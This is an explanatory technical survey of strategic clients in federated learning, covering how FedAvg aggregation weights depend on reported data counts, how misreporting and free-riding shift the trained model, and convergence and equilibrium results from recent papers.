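# Strategic clients in federated learning: incentives, aggregation weights, equilibrium and convergence

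## How federated averaging weights its participants and how they can change their weight

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its holders. Each holder, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the changed copy, but not the data, to a central server. The server combines the copies and sends out the result for another round. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph could help train a keyboard or an image classifier but is too private to collect in a data centre. Hospitals and banks have the same privacy problem with their records.

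The server usually weights each client's copy of the model by how much data the client says it used, so clients can change their weight by changing the amount they use or report. Training takes computing time and staff and gives up some privacy, so a hospital may well use only half its records if that would give it nearly as good a model. A strategic client picks whatever action leaves it best off after accounting for these burdens.

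### One round

There are $m$ clients. The model $x$ is a long list of numbers, its parameters, and the loss $f_i(x)$ measures how badly the model does on client $i$'s data. One round of federated averaging (FedAvg) runs as follows.

1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current $x$.
2. Each of them trains. It cuts its $N_i$ examples into small batches, computes for each batch the gradient of the loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves its copy of $x$ a small step the other way. It may go through its data several times.
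3. Each client uploads its copy $x_i$ together with the number $N_i$, its contribution.
4. The server adds up the contributions to get $S$, gives client $i$ the aggregation weight $p_i = N_i/S$, and takes the weighted average $\sum_i p_i x_i$ as the new $x$.

If a model had a single parameter, and clients with 100 and 300 examples sent back 1.0 and 2.0, federated averaging would set the parameter to 1.75. A plain average would give 1.5.

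The weights $p_i$ determine the objective that training aims to minimise, $f(x) = \sum_i p_i f_i(x)$. When every client takes one step on all its data, averaging their copies of the model is equivalent to one gradient step on $f$. McMahan and colleagues let clients take many steps between uploads, because phones upload at 1 MB/s or less, and this cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. Averaging then only approximates gradient descent on $f$, because each copy drifts towards its own client's minimum.

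In their version, a client with more data also takes more steps. A client with 600 examples that goes through them five times in batches of 10 takes 300 steps. So $N_i$ affects both the client's weight and how far its copy of the model moves. *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (Maleki, Raghavan and Yousefian, 2026) removes the second effect by giving every client the same number of steps per round.

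### Why data size, and who checks it

With weights $N_i/S$, every training example counts equally, so the weighted objective is the average loss over all the examples, which is what the server would minimise if it had pooled the data. The makers of Flower, a widely used open-source framework for federated learning, justify the weighting on this ground. *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adds that the weighting reduces the noise from clients with few samples and is easy to implement. The simplest alternative, described in *Federated Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024), is to give every client a weight of $1/m$. This requires no knowledge of the clients' data, but a client with ten examples then has as much influence as one with ten thousand.

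The server normally cannot check a client's example count because it never sees the data. In Flower's *Quickstart PyTorch*, the client's program reports this number under the label "num-examples". By default, the server code in Flower's *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.fedavg* (2025) uses the reported value as the weight. It checks that the replies contain the expected records, but not whether the number is true. Organisations that train together often have contracts, but Nakamura (2026) points out in *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* that a contract does not verify that anyone did the agreed training. Nakamura uses the plain average for this reason.

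### How a client changes its weight

A client can change its weight by training on fewer examples, reporting a false number of examples, or staying out, which sets its weight to zero. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) lists the number of training images from each of the six centres in a skin-lesion benchmark: 9,930, 3,163, 2,691, 1,807, 655 and 351. To help show how much each action changes the weight, the table calculates the weights of three of the centres from those counts.

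| What happens | Largest centre | Second centre | Smallest centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six use and report everything | 53.4% | 17.0% | 1.9% |
| The largest trains on half its images | 36.4% | 23.2% | 2.6% |
| The largest stays out | 0% | 36.5% | 4.0% |
| The smallest reports 10,000 images | 35.2% | 11.2% | 35.4% |

If the largest centre halves its data, it loses only about a third of its weight, because the total $S$ falls too. One more example raises a client's weight $p_i$ by about $(1-p_i)/S$, so a hundred extra images add half a percentage point to the smallest centre's weight and a quarter of a point to the largest's. Each client's weight also depends on the other clients' choices, which makes this a problem in game theory.

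A client that trains on fewer examples saves money but loses influence. Staying out saves more, but the client usually loses the shared model as well. A client that overstates its number of examples gains influence without spending more, since the smallest centre in the last row still trains on 351 images. Wu and colleagues found that inflated counts lower the shared model's accuracy.

A client's weight can fall for reasons that are not strategic. *Convergence of Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2025) starts from the observation that clients in practice come and go with unknown and possibly biased probabilities. McMahan and colleagues give the example of American and British English speakers, whose phones are likely to be charging at different hours, so the weights shift with the time of day.

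A client can also change its update while its weight stays the same, by sending back a copy of the model that honest training would not have produced. Saboteurs do this, for instance by reversing the sign of their update. So do the clients in Nakamura's study that skip training and submit the difference between the last two shared models as their own work. The change can also be innocent. *Nonlinear Equilibrium Transitions in a Potential Game Model for Federated Learning* (Liu, Wang and Zuazua, 2024) lets clients choose how many local steps to take while the weights stay fixed at their data shares, so a client that takes fewer steps sends a less trained copy that counts as much as before.

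In most of this literature, clients choose a contribution and the server computes their weight from it. In the model of Maleki and colleagues, each client picks $N_i$ between a minimum and a maximum, and $p_i$ follows. One exception is *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* (Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues, 2026), in which each client reports how well the shared model would serve it at different weights, and the least it would accept, and the server then sets the weights. Clients in that paper did best at a weight strictly between 0 and 1, rather than at the largest weight they could get. In another exception, *SP-CACW* (2026), a single selfish client collects gradients from its peers and weights them to benefit its own model.

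### The vocabulary of games

Suppose two hospitals, A and B, train a model together, and a model trained on $S$ thousand examples gives each hospital a payoff of $12S - S^2$, for $S$ up to 6. The payoff is 11 for one thousand examples, 32 for four thousand and 36 for six thousand, so extra data helps less and less. A hospital that contributes $N_i$ thousand examples bears a cost of $N_i^2$, which is 1 for one thousand, 4 for two thousand and 9 for three thousand. Each hospital cares about its payoff minus its cost.

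A client's best response is its best choice given what the others do. If B contributes nothing, A does best with 3 thousand, which leaves it $27 - 9 = 18$. If B contributes 2 thousand, A does best with 2 thousand, which leaves it $32 - 4 = 28$. In general, A's best response is $3 - N_B/2$, so each hospital's best contribution falls as the other's rises.

When both hospitals contribute 2, each is giving its best response to the other. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither gains by changing its contribution alone. In this game, the hospitals would also converge to the equilibrium by responding to each other in turn. If A starts at 3, B answers with 1.5, A with 2.25 and B with 1.875, and their contributions approach 2. Not all games behave this way. In their survey *Incentive Mechanisms for Federated Learning*, Tu, Zhu and colleagues (2021) warn that a game may have several Nash equilibria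 or none.

Free-riding means using the shared model while contributing little or nothing. If the costs change to a flat 4 per thousand for A and 6 per thousand for B, the only equilibrium is for A to contribute 4 thousand and B nothing. Both get a model worth 32, but A bears a cost of 16 and B bears none, and the model learns only from A's patients. *Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents* (2025) attributes free-riding to rewarding every participant directly by the model's accuracy, as happens here.

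Individual rationality is the condition that each client is at least as well off taking part as staying out. With the first set of costs, each hospital can get 18 alone and 28 in the federation. If joining also carries a fixed cost of 12 for lawyers and servers, each is left with 16 and does better alone, so the federation falls apart although the joint model is better. Tu and colleagues require only that a client's utility not be negative, a condition that 16 would meet. The stricter comparison is the relevant one for a hospital able to train its own model, and Yashwanth and colleagues use it. Their client joins only if the shared model performs better than its own on held-out data. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) treats staying out as a fixed outside option and lets the threshold for joining vary from client to client.

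The last pair of terms concerns how many equilibria there are. Let $F_i$ be client $i$'s marginal cost minus its marginal payoff, so that a positive $F_i$ means the client would like to cut back. A game is monotone if, for any two sets of contributions $N$ and $N'$,

$$\sum_i \big(F_i(N) - F_i(N')\big)(N_i - N_i') \ge 0,$$

and strongly monotone if the sum is at least $\mu \sum_i (N_i - N_i')^2$ for some fixed $\mu > 0$. The condition does for several players what convexity does for one function. Compare the contributions (3, 1) and (1, 3). With the cost $N_i^2$ the sum comes to 16 and the squared distance to 8, a ratio of 2, and no other pair gives a lower ratio. The game is strongly monotone with $\mu = 2$, and (2, 2) is its only equilibrium.

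If both hospitals are instead charged a flat 4 per thousand, the sum for the same two points is 0. The game is then monotone but not strictly monotone, and every split that adds up to 4 thousand is an equilibrium. The hospitals' total is the same in all of these equilibria, but A's weight could be anything from 0 to 1, and training would minimise a different function for each weight.

### What it means for training to converge

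A convex loss is shaped like a single bowl. For example, gradient descent on $f(x) = (x-3)^2$, starting at 0 with steps of a quarter of the gradient, moves to 1.5, 2.25, 2.625 and on towards the minimum at 3. For convex losses, Maleki and colleagues bound the gap between the loss that training reaches and the lowest possible loss.

Neural networks have non-convex losses, which can have several separate minima. For example, $(x^2-1)^2$ has minima at $-1$ and $1$ and a peak between them at 0. All three are stationary points, where the gradient is zero. For non-convex losses, the usual guarantee is that training gets close to a stationary point, because, as *SP-CACW* explains, finding the global minimum is generally intractable. The theorem of Maleki and colleagues for this case bounds the expected squared size of the gradient at a model drawn at random from the later part of the run, but a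 small gradient alone does not distinguish a good model from a mediocre one.

Averaging two good models may produce a bad one. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on 600 examples each and averaged them. The average performed poorly when the networks had started from different random parameters, but it beat both networks when they had started from the same ones. FedAvg gives every client the same starting parameters in each round, which is the favourable case, but the evidence for this is experimental and does not prove that averaging will work.

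### Hospitals and phones

Researchers divide federated learning by the type of client. Cross-silo federated learning joins a few organisations, typically 2 to 100 according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019). Cross-device learning may involve up to $10^{10}$ phones and other devices. Organisations run their clients in data centres and can take part in every round, according to *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021). McMahan and colleagues expected phones to join only while charging on unmetered wi-fi, and for a few rounds a day.

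The strategic difference between phones and hospitals is one of scale. Among 100,000 phones with 600 examples each, a phone has a weight of 0.00001. Its owner gets practically the same model whether it trains or not, so in theory the incentive to free-ride is stronger than for any hospital. But the software usually takes part automatically, so the owner seldom faces a choice. A hospital does face one, and its choice can noticeably change every participant's weight, as the table shows. Yashwanth and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable to assume that phones are passive clients, but unreasonable to assume the same of organisations.

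A hospital may revise its contribution after every round, which changes the weights and therefore the function that training minimises. To predict the outcome, we need to know whether the clients' choices $N_i$ approach equilibrium values $N_i^*$, so that each weight approaches a fixed $p_i^*$. If they do, we also need to know what model training reaches.

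## Optimisation theory: what the weights do to the trained model

The server's average depends on the clients' weights, whatever their reasons for contributing much or little. We can therefore start by taking the weights as given and working out which model the training reaches, before considering strategy.

When every client takes a single step of size $\eta$ on all its data in each round, averaging their models amounts to one gradient step on the weighted objective. The steps vanish only where $\sum_i p_i\nabla f_i(x)=0$, so FedAvg moves toward a stationary point of the objective defined by the weights in use. If the intended objective has different weights, further rounds only bring the model closer to a stationary point of the wrong objective.

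### The gradient error

Let $p_i^*$ be the weights that the server means to use. They might be the clients' true shares of the data or, once clients choose their contributions, their shares at equilibrium. These weights define the objective $f^*(x)=\sum_i p_i^*f_i(x)$. The direction in which training actually moves is the intended gradient plus an error $e(x)$:

$$\sum_i p_i\nabla f_i(x)=\nabla f^*(x)+e(x),\qquad e(x)=\sum_i (p_i-p_i^*)\,\nabla f_i(x).$$

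Both sets of weights sum to one, so the differences $p_i-p_i^*$ sum to zero, and subtracting the same vector from every client's gradient leaves $e$ unchanged. Wrong weights therefore matter only to the extent that the clients' gradients disagree. If two hospitals had statistically identical patients, either could inflate its count without moving the target. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality makes this precise:

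$$\|e\|^2\le\Big(\sum_i\frac{(p_i-p_i^*)^2}{p_i}\Big)\Big(\sum_i p_i\|\nabla f_i-\nabla f\|^2\Big).$$

The left factor is the chi-square distance between the two sets of weights, and the right factor measures the disagreement. The distance is infinite if a client included in the server's objective does not take part in training, because training then gets no information about that client's data.

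In a convex example, client 1 has the loss $x^2/2$ and client 2 has the loss $(x-1)^2/2$. The weighted gradient $p_1x+p_2(x-1)=x-p_2$ is zero at $x=p_2$, so the trained model equals client 2's weight. If each client has 1,000 examples and reports them accurately, the model is 0.5 and both clients have a loss of 0.125. If client 2 instead reports 3,000 examples, its weight becomes 3,000/4,000 and the model moves to 0.75. Client 1's loss rises to 0.281 and client 2's falls to 0.031. The average loss over the 2,000 real examples rises from 0.125 to 0.156.

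The two gradients differ by 1 at every $x$, so the error is $-0.25$ everywhere. The bound is exact here, since the chi-square distance of 1/3 times the disagreement of 0.1875 is $0.0625=0.25^2$. A small misreport lowers the client's own loss much more than it raises the average loss. If client 2 gains 0.01 in weight, its own loss falls by about 0.005, while the average loss rises by only 0.00005.

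### Errors that last and errors that fade

Suppose that $f^*$ is $L$-smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved, and that $\eta\le 1/L$. Each round then satisfies

$$f^*(x_{t+1})\le f^*(x_t)-\frac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla f^*(x_t)\|^2+\frac{\eta}{2}\|e_t\|^2.$$

The intended loss is sure to fall as long as the intended gradient is longer than the error. Progress can stop when they are equally long, as they are at 0.75 in the example. Adding up the inequality over $T$ rounds gives

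$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\nabla f^*(x_t)\|^2\le\frac{2\,(f^*(x_0)-f^*_{\min})}{\eta T}+\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|e_t\|^2,$$

where $f^*_{\min}$ is the lowest value of $f^*$. The term from the starting point shrinks like $1/T$. The average squared error does not shrink if the weights stay wrong, and this is the floor that more training cannot remove. Sun and Tao (2026), in *A Consistency Principle for Federated Learning*, prove the inequality for noisy updates, which adds $L\eta$ times the average variance of the update. Smaller steps or larger batches reduce the noise term, but a persistent bias survives both.

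An error that fades to zero leaves no floor. If an error of 0.25 halves every round, the sum of the squared errors never exceeds about 0.083, and their average over 100 rounds is 0.0008, compared with 0.0625 for a constant error. The average squared error tends to zero whenever the error does, but it falls more slowly if the error fades slowly.

This argument needs a bound on the clients' gradients, because a small weight error multiplied by a large gradient may still be large. Maleki and colleagues, who derive their weights from a game, split the gradient in the same way and assume such a bound. Their non-convex guarantee applies only from late in training, because the weights must first come close to their final values.

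### When a small change of weight moves the model far

In the convex example the model moves smoothly with the weight. For a non-convex loss it need not. Let client 1 have the loss $(x^2-1)^2$, with minima at $-1$ and $1$, and let client 2 have the loss $x$, so that client 2 always prefers a smaller $x$. The weighted objective $p_1(x^2-1)^2+p_2x$ has a zero gradient where

$$x-x^3=\frac{p_2}{4p_1}.$$

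For positive $x$, the left-hand side has a maximum of 0.385, at $x=0.577$. The minimum near 1 therefore exists only while $p_2/p_1$ is below 1.54, which means $p_2$ is below about 0.61. The table shows where gradient descent with small steps ends up when it starts at 1 and client 1 has 400 examples.

| Client 2's examples | $p_2$ | Trained model | Client 1's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.500 | 0.84 | 0.089 |
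| 600 | 0.600 | 0.65 | 0.331 |
| 615 | 0.606 | 0.59 | 0.418 |
| 616 | 0.606 | −1.15 | 0.111 |

One more example from client 2 removes the minimum, and the model moves to the other side. Client 1 gains here because its loss is as low at $-1$ as at 1. It would lose if its loss had a much higher minimum on the left.

The jump is also hard to undo. If client 2 cuts back to 300 examples, the minimum near 1 exists again, but the model stays on the left, at $-1.08$. In the convex example, the model returns to 0.5 as soon as the weights return to their original values. So a bound that allows for a temporary weight error guarantees only that the gradient becomes small, and the error may still have determined which stationary point training reached.

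A small gradient can mislead in another way too. With 616 examples, the gradient at $x=0.577$ is only 0.00016, so training moves past this point very slowly, and a test based on gradient size would count the model as converged. This example has a single parameter. How often a real network is near such a threshold is an empirical question that the theorems below do not answer.

### Unequal work and biased averages

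Clients' effective weights can differ from the intended ones even when no client misreports. *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) showed this for clients that take different numbers of local steps. A client that takes $\tau_i$ steps sends back an update about $\tau_i$ times as long as a single step, so its effective weight is proportional to $p_i\tau_i$. In the convex example, if both clients have equal data but client 1 takes 10 steps and client 2 takes 30, training with a small step size ends at 0.75, as it did with the false report. The paper calls this objective inconsistency.

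Their theorem for non-convex losses has three assumptions:

- Every client's loss is smooth.
- The gradients from small batches are right on average and have bounded variance.
- The clients' gradients differ by a limited amount, which a constant $\kappa^2$ measures.

Under these conditions FedAvg approaches a stationary point of the objective with the effective weights. The smallest squared gradient over $T$ rounds decreases as $1/\sqrt{m\bar\tau T}$, where $\bar\tau$ is the average number of local steps. For the intended objective, the smallest squared gradient may instead level off at a nonzero value of up to $2\chi^2\kappa^2$, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-square distance defined above. In the convex example this bound is 0.167 and the true value is 0.0625. Wang, Liu and colleagues also constructed a case in which the limit is of order $\chi^2\kappa^2$, so no better proof could remove this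 term.

Their remedy, FedNova, divides each update by the client's number of steps before averaging. It removes the floor and keeps the rate, even if the number of steps changes from round to round. With 16 clients and 100 rounds on the CIFAR-10 image benchmark, it raised accuracy from 60.7% to 66.3%.

Horvath, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *FedShuffle* that clients with more data also take more steps in the original form of FedAvg, so their effective weight is proportional to $N_i^2$. In the convex example, a client that trains on 3,000 examples against the other client's 1,000 would pull the model to 0.9, while a client that reports 3,000 without training on that many would pull it to 0.75. Horvath and colleagues cancel the extra factor of $N_i$ by giving clients with more data smaller steps.

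They also found a bias in the common practice of rescaling weights to sum to one when a server picks only some clients in a round. Suppose three clients hold 1, 2 and 3 examples and the server picks two of them at random. The smallest client has a weight of 1/3 when paired with the middle one, 1/4 when paired with the largest, and 0 when it isn't picked, so its average weight is 7/36, or 0.194, compared with its 0.167 share of the data. The middle client gets 0.356 instead of 0.333 and the largest 0.45 instead of 0.5. Dividing each client's intended weight by its probability of being picked removes the bias, although the weights in a single round may then not sum to one. With both corrections, the squared gradient falls like $1/\sqrt T$ for non-convex losses.

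Correcting the objective does not always improve accuracy. On a benchmark of Shakespeare's text, without momentum, FedShuffle reached 59.6% and plain FedAvg 48.6%, but FedNova, which also corrects the objective, reached 43.3%. In *Federated Minimax Optimization with Client Heterogeneity*, Sharma, Panda and Joshi (2023) found that the mismatch also occurs in minimax problems, where one set of parameters is trained against another, as in generative adversarial networks. Dividing by the number of steps removes it there too.

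### Client drift

Local training can shift the model even if every client has the right weight and takes the same number of steps. Suppose two equally weighted clients have the losses $x^2/2$ and $10(x-1)^2/2$. The weighted objective has its minimum at $10/11$, or 0.909, and training with one local step per round reaches it. If each client instead trains until it reaches its own minimum, the clients send back 0 and 1, which average to 0.5. This effect, called client drift, did not appear in the earlier convex example because both losses had the same curvature.

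*Faster to the Wrong Answer* (Wang, 2026) calculates the exact worst case for quadratic losses. If all curvatures lie between $\mu$ and $L$ and clients train to their own minima, the model can end up as far as $\frac{L-\mu}{2\mu L}\zeta$ from the right one, where $\zeta$ is the root-mean-square size of the clients' gradients at the right model. In the example this is $0.45\times0.909=0.409$, which equals the distance from 0.909 to 0.5. Fewer or smaller local steps reduce this error but make the averaged problem harder to solve, so convergence may take more rounds.

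A smaller step size reduces drift, but no choice of step size corrects a wrong weight. Sun and Tao bound the squared drift error by $L^2$ times the average squared distance that the clients' copies travel from the shared model, and this distance shrinks with the step size. The weight error $e$ does not depend on the step size.

### Clients that come and go

A client that the server does not pick has a weight of zero in that round. Sampling is unbiased if each client's weight, on average, equals its weight in the training objective. Fraboni, Vidal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A General Theory for Client Sampling in Federated Learning* that, under unbiased sampling, the variance of the weights enters the non-convex convergence bound only multiplied by the step size. The variance therefore acts like noise, and its contribution to the bound vanishes as the step size shrinks.

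Bounds that add up squared errors, like the one above, are loose when the errors cancel. In the convex example, if client 2's weight alternates between 0.25 and 0.75 and $\eta=0.1$, the model stays within 0.014 of 0.5, although the squared error in the weight is 0.0625 in every round.

Fraboni and colleagues compared two ways of picking $s$ of the $m$ clients: sampling them in proportion to their data and weighting them equally, or sampling them uniformly and scaling up their weights. Uniform sampling has the better guarantee when $\sum_i p_i^2\le 1/(m-s+1)$. For the six skin-lesion centres described earlier, with three picked per round, the sum is 0.35 and the threshold is 0.25, so sampling in proportion to data has the better guarantee.

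All this assumes that the server controls who takes part. Wang and Ji (2023), in *A Lightweight Method for Tackling Unknown Participation Statistics in Federated Averaging*, considered clients that take part with unknown probabilities $q_i$. If client $i$ has a constant weight $\omega_i$, training minimises an objective that weights client $i$ in proportion to $\omega_iq_i$. If client 2 is available three times as often as client 1, the convex example again ends at 0.75.

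The ideal weight is $1/q_i$, which FedAU estimates by averaging the number of rounds between a client's appearances. A client that appears about every 50 rounds therefore gets a weight of about 50. Since one long absence early on could produce a very large weight, FedAU counts any gap longer than $K$ rounds as $K$. Lowering $K$ makes the estimate less noisy but more biased.

Wang and Ji first proved a convergence bound for non-convex objectives under arbitrary given weights, with a separate penalty proportional to the average of $(q_i\omega_{i,t}-1)^2$. The bound requires either weights within about 11% of the ideal ones or a bounded gradient. They then showed that FedAU's penalty falls like $\log^2T/T$ if $K$ grows like $\log T$, which is faster than the usual $1/\sqrt T$ rate. Not knowing the participation probabilities therefore has little effect on convergence in a long training run.

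In a simulation with 250 clients, FedAU reached 77.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 74.1% for averaging the clients that took part and 77.0% for weights based on the true participation probabilities. A client with a participation probability of 0.02 will typically appear between 172 and 228 times in 10,000 rounds rather than exactly 200, and FedAU corrects for the actual number.

The theory assumes that client participation is independent from round to round. Phones that charge every night violate this assumption. *Debiasing Federated Learning with Correlated Client Participation* (2024) handles this case with another method that estimates the participation probabilities during training.

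### Non-convex results from 2025 and 2026

Sun and Tao's inequality already covers weights that change arbitrarily from round to round and errors that depend on everything that has happened so far. Because it is so general, it gives no guarantee unless the errors are small. Recent theorems give stronger results by making assumptions about how the weights behave.

Maleki and colleagues give the most direct result for weights that change and then settle. If the weights approach their final values geometrically, the squared gradient falls like $1/\sqrt T$, and the part due to wrong weights falls faster, like $1/T$. If the weights settle at an unknown speed, the squared gradient still falls below any chosen tolerance, provided the step size is small enough. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) applies similar averaging to weights that the server learns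 together with the model. Its bound has a term that falls like $1/T$ and a term equal to the average error over the rounds, which disappears only if the errors fade.

Weights that keep changing are harder to analyse. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability*, let each client's probability of taking part change over time in an unknown way. They illustrate the problem with two clients whose quadratic losses have minima at 0 and 100. If the clients take part with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 respectively and the server averages the models it receives, the expected model settles at about 86 instead of 50. *Efficient Federated Learning against Heterogeneous and Non-stationary Client Unavailability* (2024) notes that when the probabilities keep changing, the objective being minimised is difficult, if not impossible, to write down. In a simulation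 with 100 clients on images of house numbers, stronger swings in availability reduced FedAvg's accuracy by more than 10%.

Xiang and colleagues' FedSWE algorithm multiplies a returning client's update by the number of rounds since it last took part. The server also mixes in the previous shared model to steady the average, and sends the new model only to clients that took part in the round. FedSWE converges to a stationary point of the equally weighted objective with no error floor. The proof assumes that each client's probability of taking part, averaged over any window of $P$ rounds, stays above a fixed positive level. The theorem can therefore cover a phone that is offline every night, but not a hospital that leaves for good.

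Nearly all the theorems above limit how much the clients' gradients may differ. *On Federated Averaging with Partial Participation under a General Variance Condition* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and constructs two smooth losses, both bounded below, that break any such limit. Its bound instead uses the gap between the lowest average loss and the average of the clients' own lowest losses, which is 0.125 in the convex example. The paper also proves that the gradient at the latest model goes to zero with probability one when the step sizes shrink suitably, whereas most earlier bounds concern an average over rounds or the best round. However, it assumes that the clients have equal weights and that the server picks them uniformly. The results extend to other fixed weights if each client multiplies its loss by $mp_i$, which may make the constants worse, but they do not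 cover weights that are unknown or change.

The table compares the non-convex guarantees, with $s$ clients per round where the server picks them.

| Source | Weights | Limit on gradient differences | Guarantee for the intended objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Distorted by unequal steps | Yes | Floor of order $\chi^2\kappa^2$; with FedNova, $1/\sqrt{m\bar\tau T}$ |
| Horvath and colleagues | Known, clients picked at random | Yes | $1/\sqrt T$ |
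| Wang and Ji | Unknown but constant participation rates | Yes | $1/\sqrt{mT}$ |
| Maleki and colleagues | Changing, then settling geometrically | Yes | $1/\sqrt T$ |
| Xiang and colleagues | Unknown and changing participation rates | Yes | No floor |
| Wang, Huang and colleagues | Equal, clients picked at random | No | $1/\sqrt{sT}$ |

*Convergence of Agnostic Federated Averaging* proves that, for convex losses, plain FedAvg with unknown participation converges at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$, but towards an objective that depends on which clients were available.

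The proofs of Wang and Ji and of Xiang and colleagues assume that clients participate at random, independently of the current model. A hospital that drops out because the latest model serves its patients badly breaks this assumption. Sun and Tao's inequality still holds in that case, but the weight error depends on the model, and the inequality does not guarantee that this error shrinks.

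## Equilibrium theory: how much data clients contribute and whether they join

The convergence theorems take the weights as given. To predict them, we have to work out how many examples each client will choose to use, based on how much it values the shared model and what the examples cost.

### The contribution game

Suppose that two clients train a model that is worth $1-100/S$ to each of them, and that every example costs its owner 0.0001. A model trained on 1,000 examples is worth 0.9, and one trained on 2,000 is worth 0.95. Client $i$'s net payoff is

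$$u_i=1-\frac{100}{S}-0.0001\,N_i.$$

One more example raises the model's value by about $100/S^2$. A client therefore adds examples until $100/S^2=0.0001$, at $S=1{,}000$. The other client gains just as much from each example, but the client that adds it has no reason to count that gain. If the clients counted both gains, they would continue until $200/S^2=0.0001$, at $S\approx 1{,}414$.

Two clients lose little this way, since their combined net payoff is 1.700 at equilibrium and could be at most 1.717. The loss grows with the number of clients $m$, because the equilibrium total stays at 1,000 examples while the total that maximizes combined net payoff is $1{,}000\sqrt m$. For 100 clients, that total is 10,000 examples, which gives a combined net payoff of 98, compared with 89.9 at equilibrium.

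As in the earlier example of two hospitals that pay the same flat price, the equilibrium determines the total contribution but not the split, and therefore not the weights. If the clients adjust gradually, the split depends on where they start. When each raises its contribution in proportion to its marginal gain, both raise it by the same amount, so clients that start at (100, 300) end at (400, 600), and clients that start at (300, 100) end at (600, 400).

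Even a 1% difference in cost removes this freedom. If client 2's cost is 0.000101 per example, it wants to stop at a total of 995 examples. Client 1 still wants 1,000, so it supplies all of them and gets a weight of 1, leaving client 2 with no influence.

A planner maximizing the combined payoff would also have client 1 supply all the data, since its examples are cheaper, but would ask for 1,414 examples. This would raise client 2's net payoff from 0.900 to 0.929 but lower client 1's from 0.800 to 0.788, so client 1 would refuse unless someone paid it.

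The weights behave much better when each additional example costs more than the last. Let client $i$ pay $\theta_iN_i^2/2$ in total, so that its next example costs $\theta_iN_i$. At equilibrium $100/S^2=\theta_iN_i$ for every client, which gives

$$p_i=\frac{1/\theta_i}{\sum_j 1/\theta_j},\qquad S^3=100\sum_j\frac1{\theta_j}.$$

With $\theta_1=\theta_2=2\times10^{-7}$, each client contributes 500. If $\theta_2$ doubles, the contributions become 606 and 303, so client 2's weight is one third. The planner would choose the same weights but a total about 26% larger, so selfish behavior in this game makes the model less accurate without changing the weights. If the clients value accuracy differently, selfish behavior changes the weights too. A client that cares twice as much about accuracy contributes twice as much at equilibrium, whereas the planner would still set contributions by cost alone.

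So a lot depends on the shape of the cost curve. In *Incentives in Federated Learning*, Murhekar, Yuan and colleagues (2023) argue that each additional record costs more to share because a client will share its cheapest records first. A flat price per record seems more natural when a client pays a labelling firm by the image.

For flat prices, Maleki and colleagues add a welfare function to pick one equilibrium from the set. In their simulation with five clients on handwritten digits, three clients ended up contributing their maximum and two their minimum, and repeated runs reached the same outcome. But because the welfare function depends only on the total contribution, it could not single out one equilibrium in the two-client game above, where all the equilibria have the same total.

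### Clients whose data differ

The payoff $1-100/S$ treats all examples as interchangeable, which is reasonable only if the clients draw their data from the same distribution. The simple game does not determine the aggregation weights, but a shared distribution is the one case where wrong weights do no harm.

When clients' data differ, a client's own examples usually help it more than other clients' examples do. In *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025) trained character classifiers on fixed numbers of images from two writers, varying the mixture and repeating each one 100 times. The first writer's loss fell steadily as the share of that writer's images rose.

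We can add this to the game by counting each example from the other client as a fraction $w$ of one's own, so that client 1's model is worth $1-100/(N_1+wN_2)$ and client 2's is worth $1-100/(N_2+wN_1)$. With the original flat price and $w=0.5$, the only equilibrium is 667 examples each. Neither client can rely entirely on 1,000 examples from the other, because they count as only 500.

If client 2's price doubles to 0.0002, it still contributes 276 examples, against client 1's 862, and has a weight of 0.24. It would contribute nothing only if $w$ were at least 0.71. At equal prices, the planner would have each client contribute 816 examples. The clients contribute 18% less than that, compared with 29% less when examples are interchangeable.

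Differences in data thus determine the weights and weaken free-riding, at least in this game. But the game assumes, as do Procaccia and colleagues, that more data from one client never hurts another. That assumption is doubtful when all clients share one averaged model, because one client's extra weight can raise another's loss.

### When there is no equilibrium

Murhekar and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists if every client's payoff is continuous in all contributions and concave in its own, and its cost is increasing and convex. Concave means that each extra example a client contributes adds no more to its payoff than the one before. Under these conditions, a client's best responses form a single interval. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees at least one set of contributions in which each is a best response to the others. The clients' data may differ as long as these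 conditions hold.

Concavity fails when a model is useless below some accuracy, as a diagnostic tool might be if it has to pass a regulator's test. *One for One, or All for All* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2021) constructs such a case with three clients in a circle, where each client's data contain what it and the next client need. Each client contributes one example or none and wants to reach its target while contributing as little as possible.

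If A alone contributes, C cannot reach its target, so C starts contributing. A now gets what it needs from C and stops. That leaves B without a good model, so B starts, which lets C stop, and then A has to start again. No set of contributions is stable. If training continued during this cycle, the objective would keep switching from one client's loss to another's.

In the model of Blum and colleagues, each client contributes the least data that will meet its accuracy target. They proved that an equilibrium exists if clients can contribute fractional amounts, a client's own data always raises its accuracy at or above some minimum rate, and other clients' data raise it at a bounded rate. Fractional contributions alone do not guarantee an equilibrium. Murhekar and colleagues built a version of the circle with continuous contributions, flat prices, and continuous payoffs that rise very steeply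 near one half, and it has no equilibrium either.

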